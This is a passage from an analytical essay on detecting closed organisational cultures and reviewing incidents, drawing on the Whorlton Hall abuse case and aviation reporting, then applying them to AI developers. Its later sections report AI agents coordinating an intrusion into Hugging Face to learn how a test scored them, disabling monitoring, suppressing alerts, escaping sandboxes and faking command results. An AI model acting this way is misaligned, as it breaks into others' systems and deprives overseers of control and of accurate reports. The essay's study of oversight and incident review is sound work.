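| March 2018 | Unannounced inspection after a whistleblower's warning | Two breaches of regulations, but no new rating |
| July 2018 | Unannounced visit to check the treatment of detained patients | No issues reported |
| April 2019 | Further visit | The abuse remained undetected |

The Care Quality Commission's *Cygnet Whorlton Hall* (2019), its report on the inspection that followed the programme, records the 2017 and 2018 visits. The Independent's *NHS and care regulator missed care home abuse of vulnerable patients* reports another in April 2019, less than a month before the broadcast.

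In March 2018, inspectors found long shifts and gaps in training and supervision at Whorlton Hall, all of which are now on CQC's list of warning signs. But CQC wrote the list partly in response to Whorlton Hall, so the match doesn't show that the list would have exposed a hospital whose problems weren't already known.

The inspection after the programme found that staff had used physical restraint 1,348 times in a year, nearly four times a day, in a hospital with 22 beds and only seven patients by the end. The number had been rising despite a scheme to reduce it. Frequent restraint doesn't prove abuse, because some patients in such hospitals can be violent, but it is a good reason to ask what is happening on the wards. Somebody must have recorded these restraints, since CQC could count them.

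Other evidence was misleading. CQC lists impersonal care plans as a warning sign, but even after the programme, inspectors described the plans as personalised and focused on recovery. An inspector who relied on the files would have found this warning sign absent, yet the same inspectors found that staff ignored the plans in several cases.

The patients' assurances in March 2018 had been misleading too. In his 2019 statement for CQC, Paul Lelliott pointed to staff deliberately concealing abuse and to patients who might be too frightened to describe how staff treated them. An inspector who interviews frightened patients in the building where they live can hear several reassuring accounts that all result from the same fear.

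CQC had also mishandled a warning from its own staff. Barry Stanley-Wilkinson, who led the 2015 inspection, objected when his report went unpublished. According to CQC, an independent review by David Noble concluded that it was wrong to withhold the report. BBC News' *Whorlton Hall abuse* says one of the main reasons for doing so was that the report was considered "not of publishable quality", with too little evidence for some findings. Checking evidence before publishing is reasonable, but Noble's conclusion suggests that an inspectorate can let a concern go unpublished, much as a care home can lose an incident report.

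### What Glynis Murphy recommended

CQC asked Glynis Murphy, a clinical psychologist, whether it could have recognised the abuse earlier. Her first report, in March 2020, found that CQC had followed its procedures, according to CQC. This finding casts more doubt on the procedures than a careless inspection would have, because more diligent inspectors using them might also have missed the abuse.

The Challenging Behaviour Foundation's *CQC Releases Independent Review into Whorlton Hall by Prof. Glynis Murphy* lists methods that might have detected the abuse: in-depth interviews with patients and families, cameras, and interviews with short-term staff who had left. Former temporary staff are a promising source because they have seen the daily routine and no longer depend on the manager for work. Murphy also recommended making more unannounced visits in the evenings and at weekends, compiling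 a list of "red flags" from information CQC already held, and treating any abuse that came to light as probably the "tip of the iceberg".

The foundation, a charity for people with learning disabilities whose behaviour others find challenging, complained that much of this was old advice. In 2012 it had supported family carers who joined CQC's inspections of 150 services, and they had made many of the same recommendations.

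Murphy's second report followed in December 2020. According to CQC, she proposed that no service should be rated "good" or "outstanding" if it often used restraint, seclusion or segregation, or if it couldn't show how it supported whistleblowers. This would prevent high scores elsewhere from offsetting a few strong warning signs. She also asked CQC to trial a questionnaire about staff culture and to write guidelines on when to use open or hidden surveillance to gather evidence.

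According to HealthInvestor's *Failing to protect*, CQC's chief executive, Ian Trenholm, had argued that even the most meticulous inspection can't be sure of uncovering poor care. He was probably right about inspections that last a day or two. But *Panorama* exposed the abuse by filming secretly, so an observer staff don't recognise as an inspector may see much more.

### What CQC's newer methods found

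CQC reported on its own progress in 2022. It had trained 2,000 operational staff to identify closed cultures. Between April 2021 and January 2022, 56% of its new inspections of services for autistic people and people with a learning disability included time outside normal hours. In 2021, whistleblowing enquiries about these services rose by 20% and enforcement action by 25%.

These figures show that CQC was looking harder for closed cultures, but not how accurately it identified them. CQC had been running campaigns to encourage feedback, which could produce more enquiries without any change in care. Enforcement could have risen because inspectors found more closed cultures, or because they acted on problems they would previously have tolerated. CQC introduced its first set of closed-culture risk indicators only at the end of 2021, so the indicators can explain very little of that year's increases.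 To judge the indicators, we would need to know how many flagged services turned out to have a closed culture, and how many services with a closed culture were not flagged.

CQC's evaluation team reported that more than 70% of staff surveyed thought their team understood the risk well. Inspectors often mentioned "gut feelings" based on experience, which they could not always report or act on. Such feelings may be useful, since an experienced inspector can notice a tense silence that isn't covered by any form, but a provider can't easily answer an accusation based on a gut feeling.

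### False alarms

Lawyers objected to the signs almost as soon as CQC published them. HCR Law's *The CQC's new "Closed Cultures" guidance* (2020) argues that the signs are so broad that inspectors could apply them to "almost any service" at one time or another. Under the version it examined, inspectors could conclude from a single sign that a closed culture had developed or was developing. HCR Law feared that inspectors would interpret the signs inconsistently and that good providers would face undeserved scrutiny.

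The firm was writing for care providers, who have an interest in lighter inspection, but its objection is a good one. *Do care homes deliver person-centred care?*, a large survey of English care home staff, found that workers reported some abuse or neglect in 91 of 92 care home units. Most of it was neglect, and very few workers reported physical abuse. An inspector who treated any report of poor care as a sign of a closed culture would have flagged all 91 units.

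Even a selective warning sign produces many false alarms if closed cultures are uncommon. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 organisations have a closed culture, and that inspectors using the sign flag 80% of those and 20% of the others. They would flag 40 organisations with a closed culture and 190 without one.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed culture | 40 | 10 | 50 |
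| No closed culture | 190 | 760 | 950 |
| Total | 230 | 770 | 1,000 |

The share of flagged organisations that really are closed is:

40 ÷ 230 ≈ 17%

So about five out of six flagged organisations don't have a closed culture, and the inspectors have still missed ten that do. They could require a second sign that is just as accurate and independent of the first. Of the 70 organisations with both signs, 32 (46%) would then have a closed culture, but the number missed would rise from 10 to 18. Real signs are rarely independent, though. A shortage of staff can cause long hours, poor training and late paperwork, so an inspector who finds all three may have found only one problem.

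Researchers have tested warning signs against real data, though for poor hospital care in general rather than closed cultures. CQC once gave each English hospital trust a risk score based on about 150 indicators, including death rates, staff surveys and whistleblowers' reports. *Intelligent Monitoring?* (Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with the results of 103 later inspections. When trusts were divided into high and low risk, the scores correctly predicted whether inspectors would find good or poor performance in only 47.6% of cases. Inspectors judged 82 of the 103 to be performing poorly, so always predicting poor performance would have been right about 80% of the time.

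The scores did a little better at identifying the worst trusts. Of the 27 results in the highest risk band, six (22%) were "inadequate", compared with seven (9%) of the other 76. The band therefore contained fewer than half of the 13 inadequate results, and 21 of its 27 results were false alarms.

Allen, Walshe and colleagues (2019), in *Do performance indicators predict regulator ratings of healthcare providers?*, tried to find a better way of combining the indicators. Their model reproduced every overall rating for the trusts they built it on, but for trusts inspected later it was right 24% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. With many indicators and few trusts, a model can fit past cases perfectly by picking up coincidences. A list of warning signs based on a handful of famous scandals could have the same weakness.

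Both studies treat the inspectors' ratings as correct, but Whorlton Hall's "good" ratings show that inspectors can be wrong, so some of the mismatches could be their mistakes.

For closed cultures, nobody has reliable figures like the 80% and 20% in the example. *Detection and prevention of abuse of adults* (Collins and Murphy, 2021) reviewed 48 studies of abuse in services for people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Poor management, staff shortages and weak outside monitoring came up repeatedly as risk factors. But most of the studies had serious weaknesses, such as not comparing these services with similar ones where there was no abuse, and only six discussed tools for detecting abuse. One small study compared low- and high-performing services and found no difference in staff turnover, although high turnover is on CQC's list. It did find that staff expected different things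 of each other, including a norm of "never making a mistake" in the low-performing service.

The false-alarm rate matters less if inspectors use a warning sign only to decide where to look next. Visiting 230 organisations to find 40 closed ones may be worthwhile, but publicly accusing all 230 would be unfair to 190 of them.

### How organisations treat bad news

In *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), the sociologist Ron Westrum proposed a simpler test, which is to look at how information flows through an organisation, especially what happens when someone brings bad news.

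| Type | The person who brings bad news | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pathological, where people mainly pursue personal power | Managers punish them | Managers look for a scapegoat |
| Bureaucratic, where people mainly protect their department and its rules | Managers neglect them | Managers decide who was responsible under the rules |
| Generative, where people mainly pursue the organisation's mission | Managers train people to do it | Managers inquire into the cause |

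Westrum also described six responses to an anomaly. Managers can suppress the person who reports it, isolate them so that nobody hears the report, or explain the anomaly away. They can also fix the single case, fix the problem everywhere it occurs, or inquire into its root causes. In the invented care home, reminding the evening worker to check the chart fixes a single case. Removing old boxes from every trolley fixes the problem more widely, and asking why the doctor's message never reached the evening shift is an inquiry.

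An investigator can test for a closed culture by classifying how managers responded to each of an organisation's last 20 serious reports. The results are harder to fake than a statement of values, but they exclude any bad news that staff never reported.

Westrum's three types are only a rough guide, because one department can welcome bad news while another punishes it, and a manager may listen to a surgeon but ignore a cleaner. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim turned the types into survey questions and found that technology organisations with more generative cultures also delivered software better. But respondents rated both the culture and the performance of their own workplace, so those who liked their employer may have rated both highly. An organisation can also deliver software well without delivering it safely.

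### How well staff surveys predict accidents

A survey can measure *safety climate*, the priority staff believe their organisation currently gives to safety. Typical questions are whether managers act quickly on hazards and whether they ignore the rules when work is behind schedule. Safety climate is easier to measure than safety culture, which includes habits and assumptions people may not know they have.

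*Workplace safety* (2009), by Michael Christian and colleagues, combined the results of many studies. It found that work groups with a better shared safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries, with a correlation of about −0.39. The correlation was only about −0.14 when researchers used each worker's own perceptions. This is a good reason to average answers across a team, because one person's answer partly reflects their temperament and recent experience.

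Jeremy Beus and colleagues, in *Safety climate and injuries* (2010), separated studies by whether they measured safety climate before or after the injuries. An organisation's safety climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of about −0.24, while injuries predicted later safety climate slightly more strongly, at about −0.29. So part of the link arises because people who have just seen a colleague hurt think less of their employer's safety.

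A correlation of −0.24 is useful but weak. If climate scores and injury rates both follow a bell curve, an organisation in the worse half for climate has about a 58% chance of being in the worse half for injuries, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. With a correlation of −0.39, the chance is about 63%. An inspector could use such a survey to choose which of two sites to visit, but it would be a poor basis for declaring either one safe.

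Most of these studies also concern injuries to workers, such as falls and burns. The main danger at a care home or an AI developer is to other people, and staff may judge it less accurately because they don't suffer the consequences. Under-reporting also makes the figures less reliable. If frightened workers hide their injuries, a workplace with a poor climate will record few of them, and the true correlation may be stronger than the measured one.

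Surveys are more useful for revealing problems that staff already know about. In the care home survey, just over half of the staff said that potentially abusive or neglectful behaviour happened at least sometimes. Staff may have under-reported it because they feared reprisals or didn't recognise neglect, so the true figure is probably higher.

The Group Home Culture Scale, a staff questionnaire that Murphy recommends, covers topics such as divisions within the team, how much staff value residents and whether their own values match the organisation's official ones. Collins and Murphy found it the most promising of the available tools, but the evidence they cite shows only that its questions look appropriate and cover the right subjects. It doesn't establish that low scores identify abusive homes.

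### Signs that could apply to an AI developer

Nobody has validated a list of warning signs for AI developers. The signs in the following table are inferred from the warning signs used in care and from Westrum's work, which draws on aviation. They are things an investigator could look for, not findings about any company.

| Sign | What would show it at an AI developer | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
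| Implausibly low count | A team runs thousands of agent tests for months and records no breaches or near misses | Staff, auditor |
| Repeated events with no change | The same kind of sandbox escape recurs after several closed reports | Staff, auditor |
| Poor records | A report omits who knew about an incident, what they decided or why they closed it | Staff, auditor, and the public if the company publishes the report |
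| Outsiders notice first | The company learns of incidents from victims, contractors or journalists | Staff, auditor, and the public after disclosure |
| Conflicting accounts | An assessor or former employee describes an incident differently from the company | Auditor, and the public if both accounts appear |
| Hostility to questions | Managers treat a question about a test as disloyal, or blame a contractor without examining their own part | Staff, auditor, and sometimes the public |
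| Fear or futility | In an anonymous survey, staff say that reports bring trouble or achieve nothing | Staff, and an auditor with access to the answers |
| Overwork | The people who respond to alerts regularly work excessive hours before a release | Staff, auditor |
| Little outside scrutiny | Assessors can't choose which period, team or unreleased model to examine | Auditor, and the public if the terms are published |

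Every sign can have an innocent explanation. A team may have no breaches because its tests involve no network access. Accounts may conflict because a former employee knew only part of the story, and a company may refuse to answer a question because the answer would help an attacker. An auditor can often check such explanations by reading the records or interviewing the people involved, but a member of the public usually has to guess.

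There are also too few frontier AI developers to measure how often each sign misleads. CQC could in principle compare its signs with the results of thousands of inspections, but a researcher studying ten AI companies would have at most ten results, some of them connected by shared contractors. The signs' reliability also depends heavily on what proportion of these companies have closed cultures, which is unknown. In the invented example, raising that proportion from 5% to 50% would raise the share of flagged companies that actually have closed cultures from 17% to 80%.

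### What outside ratings of AI companies measure

The best-known public rating is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), from a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Its July 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators:

| Domain | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Information sharing | 10 |
| Current harms | 9 |
| Risk assessment | 6 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 |
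| Existential safety | 4 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 |

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that seven outside reviewers assigned the index's grades. They relied largely on public policies, research, news reports and company disclosures, and on a survey that five of the nine companies completed. The index therefore covers more than published policy, but still depends mostly on information that has become public.

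None of the index's six domains is devoted to how a company reviews its own incidents, but the institute's summer 2025 edition covered parts of the subject. It had one indicator on reporting serious incidents and notifying governments, and others on whistleblowing policies and how companies had treated people who spoke up. These indicators can show whether a company promises to report incidents and whether it has publicly mistreated a whistleblower, but not whether it investigates an alert properly when nobody outside knows about it.

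Axios covered the 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index on 7 July, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Several of the incidents that became public later that summer had already happened, but reviewers working from public information could not take them into account. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that the scores do not certify how safely models perform in use, and recommends them mainly for comparing how suppliers are governed.

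Public incident counts have a different weakness in that a rise can have several causes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. This rise of about 55% could reflect more harm, wider use of AI, more press interest or greater openness.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and publicly available products. They point out that such information rarely shows whether a company has softened or withheld negative findings. METR's work inside several developers is a partial exception, though the companies controlled much of what it could publish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to governance records, interview staff, assess safety culture periodically, and carry out extra reviews after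 serious incidents. An auditor with that access could check most of the signs in the table at an AI developer, but very few from published policies alone.

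## Measures that bring incidents back under review

Warning signs can show an investigator which team to examine, but someone still has to report, investigate and correct the incidents. Aviation has one institution that collects confidential reports and another that investigates accidents independently of the regulator. AI developers and lawmakers have also added measures, many of them since the summer of 2026. Each of these measures fixes only part of incident review, so it matters which part it is meant to fix.

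### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance from air traffic control allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn pilots at other airlines.

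In 1975 the FAA invited pilots and controllers to report near misses. Many were reluctant because the FAA could also suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over licences, took over collecting the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) ever since, mostly with FAA money.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a form with their name on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read it and may phone the reporter for details. They then return the strip as proof that the person reported, and remove anything else that could identify the reporter. If a hazard needs fixing soon, such as a confusing chart or runway sign, NASA alerts whoever is responsible. It also publishes a newsletter and a database that anyone can search.

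The FAA may not use a report sent to NASA to punish the person who sent it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it waives the penalty if the person reported the violation to NASA within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and did not show that they were unfit for the job, and they had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record that they broke a rule.

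Pilots therefore have a reason to report mistakes that nobody else saw, and ASRS now receives around 100,000 reports a year. This is good evidence that people will report their own errors to someone who can't punish them, but weaker evidence that reporting prevents crashes. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but ASRS's contribution is hard to isolate because aircraft, training and collision warnings have improved too. Its reports also can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose whether to send them.

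ASRS mainly improves the reporting step. It pays experts to screen every report, so it avoids the worst of the problem Carl Macrae criticised in hospitals, where reports piled up without analysis. But the experts can fully process only some of the reports, and NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert.

A similar system could help AI developers that share a contractor or a software tool. Suppose a flaw in a shared test environment causes a near miss about once a year at each of five developers. A developer that relies only on its own reports will wait a year, on average, for the first one. If all five pool their reports, the first will arrive after about ten weeks on average.

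Two features of ASRS would be harder to copy. Removing a pilot's name hides who wrote a report because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. At an AI developer, perhaps ten people know about a particular failed test, and their manager could easily guess which of them reported it. ASRS also protects pilots from FAA penalties, but an AI researcher is more likely to fear their employer than a regulator. Researchers would therefore need legal protection against dismissal as well as confidentiality.

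### Investigators separate from the regulator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates American air accidents. It began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Congress made the board fully independent with a 1974 law, because an investigator may have to criticise the regulator. The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

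The NTSB can demand records and testimony, so it doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate. It determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but can't make rules or impose fines. The Department of Transportation must answer recommendations addressed to it within 90 days, which at least puts a refusal on record. By the NTSB's own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. This rate shows considerable influence, though a board that wants its advice adopted may avoid recommending very expensive changes.

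The NTSB still needs experts from manufacturers, airlines and unions to help gather facts, but its own staff write the analysis. This keeps the main advantage of delegation at Boeing without letting the companies decide what the facts mean. However, the companies may later face lawsuits over the accident, so they have a reason to steer the investigation. American law slightly reduces that incentive by barring the use of the board's reports as evidence in suits for damages.

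A board modelled on the NTSB would improve how incidents are investigated, but only after somebody had noticed them. The NTSB rarely has this problem because airliner crashes are obvious. A similar board for AI might never have learned of the Medicare portal breach unless OpenAI had told it. Developers would need to be legally required to report incidents, and the board would need investigators who could read millions of transcripts.

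### New rules inside OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, the failures before the Hugging Face attack came mostly after somebody had noticed something. In its August technical report, OpenAI promised a new protocol for misaligned behaviour with three main parts:

- **Severity triggers.** A written framework will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents.
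- **Named owners.** The protocol will specify which security, safety and other teams must join the response.
- **Decision rights.** It will settle who can pause an activity, isolate a system, notify affected parties and approve a restart.

OpenAI now also expects responders to a severe alert to pause the activity if they can't conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. NASA's engineers faced the opposite burden of proof, because they had to justify stopping.

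Had the protocol been in place, the agents' message board would have triggered escalation on 27 June, and a designated person would have had to approve the restart on 7 July. But the rules also depend on working equipment and people willing to apply them. On 20 September the run continued for almost two and a half hours after a person acknowledged the alert. OpenAI says it is building tools that can end an evaluation if nobody responds.

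The time limit could fail less noticeably if false alarms are common. Suppose a team gets 20 severe alerts a week and each pause delays work by two hours. After a month of harmless alerts, responders under pressure to meet a deadline may start dismissing them as false positives within five minutes. OpenAI could check for this by having someone outside the team reinvestigate a random sample of dismissed alerts.

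On 16 September OpenAI added a framework for disclosing misalignment incidents. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*, any employee can flag a case to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including any that may require notifying someone outside the company, have no fixed deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have counted as complex, so the framework sets no limit on the kind of delay that angered the Australian government.

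The company also controls what enters the process. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide which cases need further investigation. This is a sensible use of their expertise, but they may share the assumptions that made a case look unimportant. OpenAI had known about its agents' edits to the German wiki and chosen not to disclose them. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that the company acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the RubyGems software repository, only after outsiders made them public.

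Anthropic announced changes on 31 August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. A pause gives a company time to find and repair gaps, but doesn't show that it has repaired them.

Outsiders have checked only parts of this work. OpenAI hired advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings and suggest improvements, and its safety committees reviewed the planned changes. METR later helped OpenAI stress-test its monitors. No one outside the company has published a check that staff follow the new protocol. At Anthropic, METR has enough access to examine the August changes, but no one has published an assessment of them either.

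An earlier case shows why someone should check that a fix works. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK's AISI found a way around all of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert testing. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version, so the public had only OpenAI's word for it.

### Six days inside OpenAI

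METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was the first real test of outside investigation after a major incident at an AI developer. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI planned for them to spend two days at its offices, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free GPT-5.6 Sol use for the analysis.

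OpenAI set the review period at 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the data the investigators reviewed came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of which resembled ones METR had proposed earlier. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident and its planned repairs. The investigators could therefore study the agents closely but not the company's decisions about them, which matter most in judging whether a culture is closed.

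The investigators could publish the general scope and terms even if OpenAI objected. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and in exchange the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They report one notable redaction, about how the main model was trained and used, and say that OpenAI otherwise removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on the draft's emphasis and tone. The right to disclose important redactions is a useful safeguard because readers can at least tell where information is missing.

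The return visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit it added 1,196 from a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and estimated that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If they had stopped after two days, they would have relied on a much smaller set of transcripts selected by OpenAI.

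Wijk and colleagues established the scale of the attack. Hugging Face had described it as an attempt to obtain the answers to a test, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. A company trying to prevent a repeat would need to know this, because hiding the answers better would not remove that motive.

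But three people could not read all this material. Even if each worked eight hours on all six days, they had:

3 × 6 × 8 = 144 hours

144 × 60 ÷ 1,300 ≈ 6.6 minutes for each transcript

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments) and would take a person days to read. The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that these analysis agents made errors and tended to adopt the perspective of the agents they were studying. The investigators could not rule out that the analysis agents had misled them. In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under study had faked some command results, though the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious.

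METR had already proposed a much fuller kind of investigation, which The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes. Independent researchers would lead it or review it in depth, and it might take weeks or months. The difference from what happened at OpenAI is large:

| METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either |
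| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Search training data for similar incidents | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned repairs address the causes | Out of scope |

For even deeper investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. This could test OpenAI's suspicion about the effect of its training rewards.

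Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the investigation for its short visits and reliance on AI analysts, and concludes that it was "not exactly a complete study". This criticism is fair, and the investigators would probably agree, since they called their own report brief and listed its weaknesses at length. They also called it an excellent precedent, which is true of the early access and the candid account of the terms. But it would be a bad precedent if other companies treated six days and a list of agreed questions as the standard for investigating a serious incident.

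### What developers must report by law

An investigator who needs an invitation can't investigate a company that doesn't offer one. Mandatory reporting is supposed to remove some of that discretion. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim (2025) identify seven choices in designing such a system:

1. what policy goal it serves
2. who sends reports and who receives them
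3. what types of incident it covers
4. whether harm must have happened or a risk is enough
5. whether reporting is compulsory
6. whether reporters are anonymous
7. what happens after a report arrives

The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. Holding companies responsible requires compulsory reports, names and penalties, while learning about hazards requires many reports of near misses, which people are more willing to send in confidence. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) was built for learning, and the main AI laws lean towards accountability for severe harm.

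| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU's AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents covered | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Largely follows California's definition | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
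| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Near misses | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception | Not covered |
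| Internal-only models | Covered | Covered | Generally not covered until a company places the model on the market |

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after SB 53.

California's deception provision is the closest any of these laws comes to a near-miss rule. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It doesn't apply to tests the developer designed to provoke that behaviour. The Hugging Face attack didn't kill or injure anyone, so a duty to report it in California would probably have depended on this provision. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the provision applied, because the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and it is unclear how much that raised the risk of a catastrophe.

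Most of the 2026 incidents fell below these thresholds, although other developers could have learned the most from them. If the thresholds were much lower and developers had to report every attempt by an agent to break a rule, a state office might receive tens of thousands of reports that it did not have the staff to read. It would be better to require prompt reports of serious breaches, including any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems, and to send ordinary near misses to a confidential system with its own analysts.

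Reporting deadlines also have a gap. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that doesn't search its transcripts has no deadline for the incidents it misses. Under such a rule, the deadline for Anthropic's January incident could have started as late as August, whatever the incident's severity. Mandatory reporting helps once someone has recognised an incident, but regulators need other ways to make companies look for incidents.

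Company procedures may also cover less than the laws suggest. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how it handles severe risks under California and EU law, covers models it has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. This is the right internal risk to single out after July, but how much is reviewed will depend on which cases a company decides to count.

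### Disclosure and the fear of lawsuits

A company that reports more gives its opponents more material to use against it. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, in the state's lawsuit, Rob Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that internal agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cited its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Cautious lawyers at other developers might well advise them to publish less.

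The same lawsuit shows the danger of leaving disclosure to the company. According to Xinhua, the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September. If the figures are right, OpenAI had not made about two thirds of these incidents public. OpenAI may have been preparing further disclosures, and the two counts may define an incident differently. Even so, the gap is fairly good evidence that a body with legal powers can learn things that voluntary reports leave out.

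Aviation offers a compromise by protecting the report without excusing the conduct. A pilot gets no waiver for a crime or a deliberate violation, and someone who sues an airline can use facts about a crash even though the NTSB's report is inadmissible. A similar AI law could prevent a prompt, honest incident report from being used as evidence against the company, but still let the state prove the same facts from logs and testimony. The protection should probably end if the company hides something important or reports late. Without such conditions, a developer could report an incident mainly to gain immunity.

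### Audits that follow a case

An audit can examine practices that never produce a reportable incident. In their January 2026 paper on frontier auditing, Brundage and colleagues define an audit as outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. They propose four assurance levels, ranging from a time-limited audit of particular systems to continuous verification that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. They recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

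The proposal helps because "independent audit" is a vague term. A company could hire a firm only to confirm that it has an incident policy, then truthfully announce that it had passed an audit. The owner of Winterbourne View, the English hospital where staff abused patients, had impressive policies. To check whether staff follow the policy, an auditor should choose some closed alerts and trace each one from the original log to the change that was supposed to result.

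Even a small sample can reveal a common failure. If 10% of a company's closed alerts had no proper investigation, an auditor who checked 20 at random would have an 88% chance of finding at least one:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If only 1% of files were bad, a sample of 20 would have about an 18% chance of including one, so 20 clean files would be weak evidence against rare failures. The calculation also assumes that the auditor picks the files, because a company that picked them could supply 20 of its best investigations and pass every time.

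The science of testing also limits what an audit can show. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings tested (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). An auditor may therefore be able to establish with more confidence that a developer ignored an alert than that its next model is safe.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

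In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that included working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". An embedded evaluator could help at every step of incident review, because someone who stays for months can see routine practices and hear about problems before the company has written a report.

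By the end of November the two companies had kept these promises to very different degrees. At Anthropic, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites TechCrunch. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's publications. It may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. No other evaluator has this much access. Groups on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers do narrower reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

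OpenAI announced its arrangements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four research groups that study AI models and agreed different terms with each. The following details come mainly from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months assessing whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would detect it | OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, and Apollo needs its formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what employees say |
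| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Covers one run; a broader assessment of monitoring still needs an agreed scope |
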